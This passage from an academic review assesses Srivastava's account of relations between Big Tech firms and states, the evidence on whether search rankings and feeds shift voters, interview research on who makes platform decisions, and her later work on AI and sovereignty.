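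The terms address herding more directly than the other American cases do. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta must stop showing them counts of likes, offer them a feed without personalized ranking, and give an independent auditor wide access to information. Alvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Unpacking the Public Health Turn in Internet Regulation*, compares the deal to the 1998 settlement between US states and tobacco companies, and thinks the health rationale could eventually extend to adults. For now, adults, including Ana, get none of these protections.

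### Whether the categories explain anything

A company and a country can depend on, resist and restrain each other at the same time. American police rely on Amazon's Ring cameras, but Ring's new encryption limits what they can get. In 2023, Amazon settled with the FTC for $5.8 million over failures that had let an employee view thousands of women's videos and hackers get into about 55,000 accounts. These examples involve different parts of the state, since the police are local and the FTC is federal. Google similarly supplies the Pentagon while fighting the Justice Department in court. The three categories work best for single episodes, because different parts of a state want different things from the same company.

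Cases can also move between categories. Srivastava lists Google's help with drone targeting under interdependence and its withdrawal from Maven under circumvention, but since 2025 its military work belongs under interdependence again. Meta's exposure to US surveillance also gave European authorities a reason to restrain it. Snowden's documents led the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems to challenge Facebook's transfers of personal data to the United States, and in 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for continuing them.

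Some cases fit two categories. Srivastava puts Google and Apple's COVID-19 contact-tracing system under interdependence because health agencies needed it. But the companies also barred those agencies from using it to collect location data, and Britain dropped its own centralized app for the companies' design in June 2020. Meta's settlement with US states is curtailment, but the states also need Meta's help to spread the new rules. Meta owes about 30 percent of the money only if TikTok and YouTube adopt the same measures and make a similar payout, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) presents the deal as a partnership and urges both rivals to join.

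The scheme doesn't explain how these episodes end. Apple fought the FBI, withdrew a feature in Britain and complied in China. China's importance to Apple as a market and a manufacturing base probably accounts for much of the difference, but the categories don't include such factors. Similarly, an American judge let Google keep its ad exchange, while *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reports the European Commission's view that only a sale of part of Google's services would fix the same conduct. Both responses count as curtailment, and the scheme doesn't explain why they differ. Srivastava sets out only to describe the relations, but this still limits what the scheme can explain.

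Amnesty's warning contains an explanation that researchers could test, that states will regulate a company less if they depend on its data. The American record counts against the simple version, since the government sued all four companies while buying from some of them. But governments may still spare the particular practices they rely on. The United States has pursued monopolies, but as Marwick (2026) notes in *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI*, it still has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Lobbying could also explain the lack of such a law.

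### Lobbying, users and China

Srivastava leaves open how far lobbying has let the companies capture the states that are supposed to regulate them, including through global economic institutions. The legal scholar Arun argues in *Restricting Platform Creep* that platforms shape the law and the public debate about their own regulation. In her view, antitrust law can reduce a company's power but cannot address the political influence that undermines the law itself.

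Users may also protect platforms from regulation. Srivastava cites the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen, who argue that platforms ally with consumers against any regulation that threatens consumers' convenience. Marwick reports that winning candidates across the United States campaigned against Big Tech in November 2026. The election did not really test Culpepper and Thelen's claim, though, because much of the campaign concerned data centers, and people who vote against a data center near their homes don't have to give up free search or fast delivery.

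Srivastava also asks whether algorithms make it harder for states to supervise the companies as partners. She wants scholars to compare the four American firms with Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, and to study how Big Tech affects the rivalry between the United States and China. She also asks whether China's "digital authoritarianism," which she sees in its repression of the Uyghurs, will remain a separate model of algorithmic governance or whether Western democracies will converge on it. The three relations are a starting point for comparing American and Chinese firms, but all her main cases of circumvention involve American companies that could refuse a government in public. A study of Chinese firms would first have to find out how a company might resist a government when it cannot safely say so in public.

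## How later research has tested, criticized and extended the argument

Curtailing Big Tech is more urgent if feeds and search results change how people vote. In her discussion of herding, Srivastava reports that Google and Facebook can influence up to 20 percent of undecided voters, her boldest figure on this point. The evidence for this figure is weaker than her wording suggests, and experiments on real feeds have found mostly small effects that vary by platform.

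### The twenty percent figure

Srivastava quotes the 20% figure from the legal scholar K. Sabeel Rahman's *The New Utilities*. It almost certainly comes from a 2015 paper by Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, which Epstein (2023) reprinted in *America's Digital Shield*, his testimony to the US Senate. Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased search rankings can shift undecided voters' preferences "by 20% or more." In Srivastava's article, the figure is "up to" 20% and covers news feeds as well as search results, although Epstein and Robertson tested only search.

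Their five experiments involved 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. For each of the first three, they recruited 102 eligible voters around San Diego and asked them about Australia's 2010 election, since Americans were unlikely to have a favorite. The participants read short biographies of the two candidates, said whom they would vote for, and then spent up to 15 minutes with a mock search engine called Kadoodle. Everyone could open the same 30 results, but one group saw pages favorable to Julia Gillard at the top, another saw pages favorable to Tony Abbott there, and a control group saw an order that favored neither. Then they all answered the same questions again.

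The percentage measures growth in the number of people who choose the favored side, as Epstein and Li (2024) explain in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, not the share of voters who changed their minds. In their experiment on opinions about AI, 246 people saw biased results. The number who chose the side their results favored rose 25 percent, from 124 before searching to 155 afterwards, but the additional 31 people make up only about 13 percent of the group. If undecided voters start out evenly split, a score of 20 percent means a net switch of 10 voters in every 100. That turns a 50–50 split into 60–40, which is still a large effect but half of what Srivastava's sentence implies.

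The laboratory also made a large effect more likely, since participants had one source of information and gave their answers right after using it. The India experiment came closer to real conditions, with more than 2,000 undecided voters in the middle of the 2014 campaign. Brookings' *Can Search Results Swing an Election?* reports that the shift there was about 12 percent. It also criticizes the researchers for assuming an equally strong effect on every undecided voter, since some don't use search engines to compare candidates.

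Epstein would reply that real campaigns are worse, because a candidate can answer a hostile advertisement with another one, but nobody can answer a ranking on a search engine that handles about 92 percent of searches outside mainland China. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, a 2025 paper from his team, adds that shifts grow when people see similarly biased content repeatedly. Both points are reasonable, but voters in a real campaign also hear from friends, television and the other candidate, and the experiments don't measure how much of the effect would remain after that.

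### What happens when a feed changes

Epstein and Robertson cite an experiment on a real platform that did change behavior. A reminder to vote, shown to 61 million Facebook users, brought more than 340,000 additional people to the polls, or about one for every 180 users who saw it. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain pointed out that Facebook could flip a close election by reminding only one side's supporters. Srivastava's figure, however, is about whom people prefer, not whether they vote.

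The largest tests of how feeds affect opinions took place around the 2020 US election, when academics working with Meta changed what consenting users saw for three months. They published the results in 2023. Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one, in an experiment with more than 20,000 people on Facebook and more than 20,000 on Instagram. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts, including more from untrustworthy sources. The same team removed reshared posts from some Facebook feeds, which sharply reduced the political news users saw. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third in an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. None of these changes had a detectable effect on political polarization. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a survey of research on how opinions form and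 spread, points out that researchers had expected one.

These results count against a strong version of herding, but less decisively than they seem to. Meta had emergency measures against misinformation in place around the election, so the ordinary feed used for comparison was slightly different from usual. The participants had also used ranked feeds for years, and three months without ranking can't undo all the effects of that, such as the accounts the algorithm had led them to follow.

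An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests that this second problem is serious. In a 2023 study published in *Nature* in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. According to *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), people who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one used the platform more and shifted toward conservative positions, while those who moved the other way showed no comparable change. The ranked feed favored conservative content and political activists over traditional news outlets. Users who saw it began following conservative activists and kept following them after switching to the chronological feed. An experiment that only turns ranking off, like Meta's, could therefore miss an effect that began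 when people first used a ranked feed.

The X experiment found no effect on people's party identification or their dislike of the other side, but a different change to the feed did affect dislike. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that reordered the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, reducing the amount of hostile partisan content some of them saw and increasing it for others. Feelings toward the opposing party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale among those who saw less of it and cooled by about the same amount among those who saw more. These shifts were small, though ten days is a short time. The kind of content a feed promotes may therefore matter more than whether an algorithm ranks it.

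Experiments on individuals can also miss changes in a debate as a whole. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* estimates that chronological feeds would consistently make the debate less segregated, even though individual users in the experiment on X did not become less polarized.

Srivastava's claim that platforms control what people see has held up well. All the feed experiments changed what participants saw, and Meta can make such changes for everyone at once. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports one such change in its title, so a user like Ana, who stops seeing news of the town council, is a realistic case. It is much less certain that she would also come to think differently about the council. The strongest evidence of an effect on political opinions comes from X, which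 isn't one of Srivastava's four companies, and no feed experiment supports the 20 percent figure.

### Who makes the decisions

These experiments can't explain why a company ranks posts as it does. Jonathan Fisher and Idayat Hassan (2025), in *Platforms are People Too*, look for an explanation inside the companies. They object that Srivastava and other IR scholars treat technology firms in the aggregate, or as the name behind a set of algorithms, when people and teams with competing aims make the consequential decisions. They also think "Big Tech" is too broad a category, because social media firms make a business of organizing public debate, whereas Amazon, Uber and PayPal play only a limited role in politics outside their own sectors.

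The point about Amazon goes too far. In January 2021, Amazon's cloud business cut off Parler, a social network popular with Donald Trump's supporters, and Apple and Google also acted against it. None of the three needed a social network to affect political speech. But Fisher and Hassan are right that a company that hosts websites has a different kind of influence from one that ranks posts, and Srivastava's article mostly does not distinguish between the two.

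Fisher and Hassan interviewed 18 current or former employees of Meta and Twitter and 15 current or former senior officials in Nigeria and Uganda. Around 20 other people connected with the companies declined to talk or didn't reply. Meta funded the project. Fisher and Hassan report that the company had no influence on the findings, but acknowledge that its money may have helped them reach its staff. The findings are hardly flattering to Meta, so the funding is probably a smaller problem than who was interviewed. Some of the former Twitter employees had seen Elon Musk dismantle their work, and the officials had reason to defend their governments' bans.

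The interviews describe companies that make their important decisions in the United States. Twitter's only African office, in Accra, had about 20 employees and was supposed to cover Nigeria and Ghana, but soon had to cover the whole continent. Musk largely closed it after he bought the company in 2022. According to the whistleblower Frances Haugen, a Facebook team spent part of 2019 drafting rules on when to remove hate speech by politicians, but Mark Zuckerberg rejected the draft and wrote his own over a weekend. Employees sometimes prevail, as in 2021, when Twitter's leaders were divided over banning Trump and gave way to pressure from their staff.

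This distance from headquarters contributed to two national bans in 2021. Uganda banned Facebook after the company removed hundreds of Ugandan government accounts. Ugandan officials told Fisher and Hassan that Facebook's regional team in Nairobi wanted a solution but had too little influence with colleagues in the United States. Nigeria banned Twitter after it took down a post by President Muhammadu Buhari. One official described a ban as partly a way to get executives "to sit down and talk." Talks followed, although Twitter reportedly refused to register as a Nigerian company or accept a local code of conduct.

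Both bans look like curtailment in Srivastava's scheme, but the Nigerian official described something closer to a bid for attention from a government with little other leverage. There is reason to be cautious about his account, since a ban also deprives a government's critics of a platform, and Fisher and Hassan warn against taking such justifications at face value. Even so, the interviews supply some of the explanation that the three relations lack, because a government's relations with a company depend partly on whether anyone with power at headquarters is listening.

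Much of Srivastava's argument survives this criticism. Fisher and Hassan adopt her description of Big Tech as a largely unaccountable private authority and call their own approach "ultimately complementary." One of their interviews strengthens her doubts about legitimacy. A Ugandan official complained that 3.5 million of his fellow citizens used Facebook and had no say in it, while the US Congress could summon Zuckerberg. Americans evidently have more of a voice than users elsewhere, though Srivastava had written as if users everywhere lacked one in much the same way. Her habit of writing about four companies as if they shared one will and one kind of influence does not survive the criticism. She had already departed from it when she credited protesting employees with Google's withdrawal from Project Maven.

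Other scholars have studied the people who run platforms. *The Myths of Platform Governance* (2025) examines how governance teams inside technology firms create order through their daily work. *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025) looks at the owners. In it, Maha Rafi Atal explains that many technology companies issue two classes of shares, which lets founders keep control and pursue their own political aims even at the expense of profit. Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler stress that the state now presses technology firms into its rivalry with China. Owners as powerful as those Atal describes would leave less room for governance teams. Haugen's story about the weekend suggests that Atal is closer to the truth, at least at Meta.

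Later work that resembles Srivastava's article was not necessarily influenced by it. Wendy Wong, in a 2024 essay for E-International Relations, urges political scientists to study Big Tech with the tools they developed for other non-state governors, which is very close to Srivastava's proposal. But Srivastava had taken her distinction between "an authority" and "in authority" from a book that Wong co-wrote, and she had cited Atal on the centralization of Big Tech. The similarities may therefore come from ideas that Wong and Atal held first. Srivastava's influence on Fisher and Hassan is clearer, because they explain her concept of private authority, cite her for it and build their criticism on it.

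### Srivastava's later work

Srivastava questioned the category of Big Tech before Fisher and Hassan did. In *Transversal Politics of Big Tech* (2023), she and four colleagues asked what kind of thing the term refers to and proposed studying Big Tech across the usual boundaries between institutions, technologies and academic disciplines. Fisher and Hassan still include that paper in the work they consider too abstract.

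Srivastava next separated the kinds of power that her 2023 article had treated together. In *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, Srivastava and Bullock (2024) sort the uses of AI by three types of power, taken from earlier work on global companies. Each type can operate in the domains of violence, markets and rights.

Instrumental power is direct influence through an actor's own resources. A company exercises it when it monitors employees with AI, which affects their right to privacy. Structural power comes from an advantageous position. The best AI models need so much data, computing power and talent that the few companies with all of these can charge everyone else monopoly prices. Discursive power shapes what people want or take for granted. Amazon's Ring doorbell can use facial recognition to identify "strangers," which may make a neighborhood seem more dangerous and increase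 support for tougher policing.

The scheme sorts examples but doesn't measure how much power each one confers. Its categories also overlap, since Ring appears again under markets, where it makes constant surveillance seem normal. But the distinction between structural and discursive power helps in analyzing herding. Srivastava and Bullock trace structural power to the ability to set an agenda, and discursive power to the ability to shape interests and desires. The feed experiments give good evidence that platforms set the agenda and weaker evidence that they change what people want.

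The draft also covers governments, and it takes up the 2023 article's idea of algorithms as authorities by considering AI agents that might govern in their own right. Srivastava and Bullock otherwise make little use of the article, citing it only in passing as a reference for the growth of private power.

They also distinguish two ways of pursuing sovereignty, a state's claim to final political authority. Governments pursue sovereignty *over* AI when they try to control the technology and its owners, as the European Union does with its AI Act. They pursue sovereignty *through* AI when they use the technology to govern better, which usually means relying on companies. The EU also does this by working with American firms on its "sovereign cloud." India wants its own AI infrastructure, but also wants to use AI to improve health care, farming and translation. Nvidia, which sells the chips used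 for AI, encourages every country to seek "sovereign AI."

The second kind is based on "hybrid sovereignty," an idea from Srivastava's 2022 book. A state that works with private actors doesn't necessarily become less sovereign, because sovereign power can come from public and private sources together. Srivastava and Bullock reject the prediction that technology firms will replace states, because companies still can't join the United Nations or sign peace treaties.

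Sovereignty over AI resembles curtailment, and sovereignty through AI resembles interdependence. The new pair adds a reason why one government would want both at once, which the three relations had only described. Srivastava and Bullock also make the testable prediction that governments will assert their supreme authority over private AI more loudly as they come to depend on it more. Srivastava still listed the paper as work in progress in August 2026.

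*Platform rule*, published online in the European Journal of International Relations on April 30, 2026, narrows Srivastava's subject to one company. It starts from Facebook's more than three billion users, a larger population than any state or other actor has ever had direct access to, and gives a political history of Facebook's rule across borders. Reaching people is easier than getting them to obey, so the number of users alone isn't a measure of how much Facebook rules. But a history of one company can follow changes in how it governs, and it avoids treating Amazon and Facebook as the same kind of ruler. The article also returns to the historical method of Srivastava's 2022 book. She is now writing a book on the wider subject, *Digital Orders: The Global Politics of Big Tech*.
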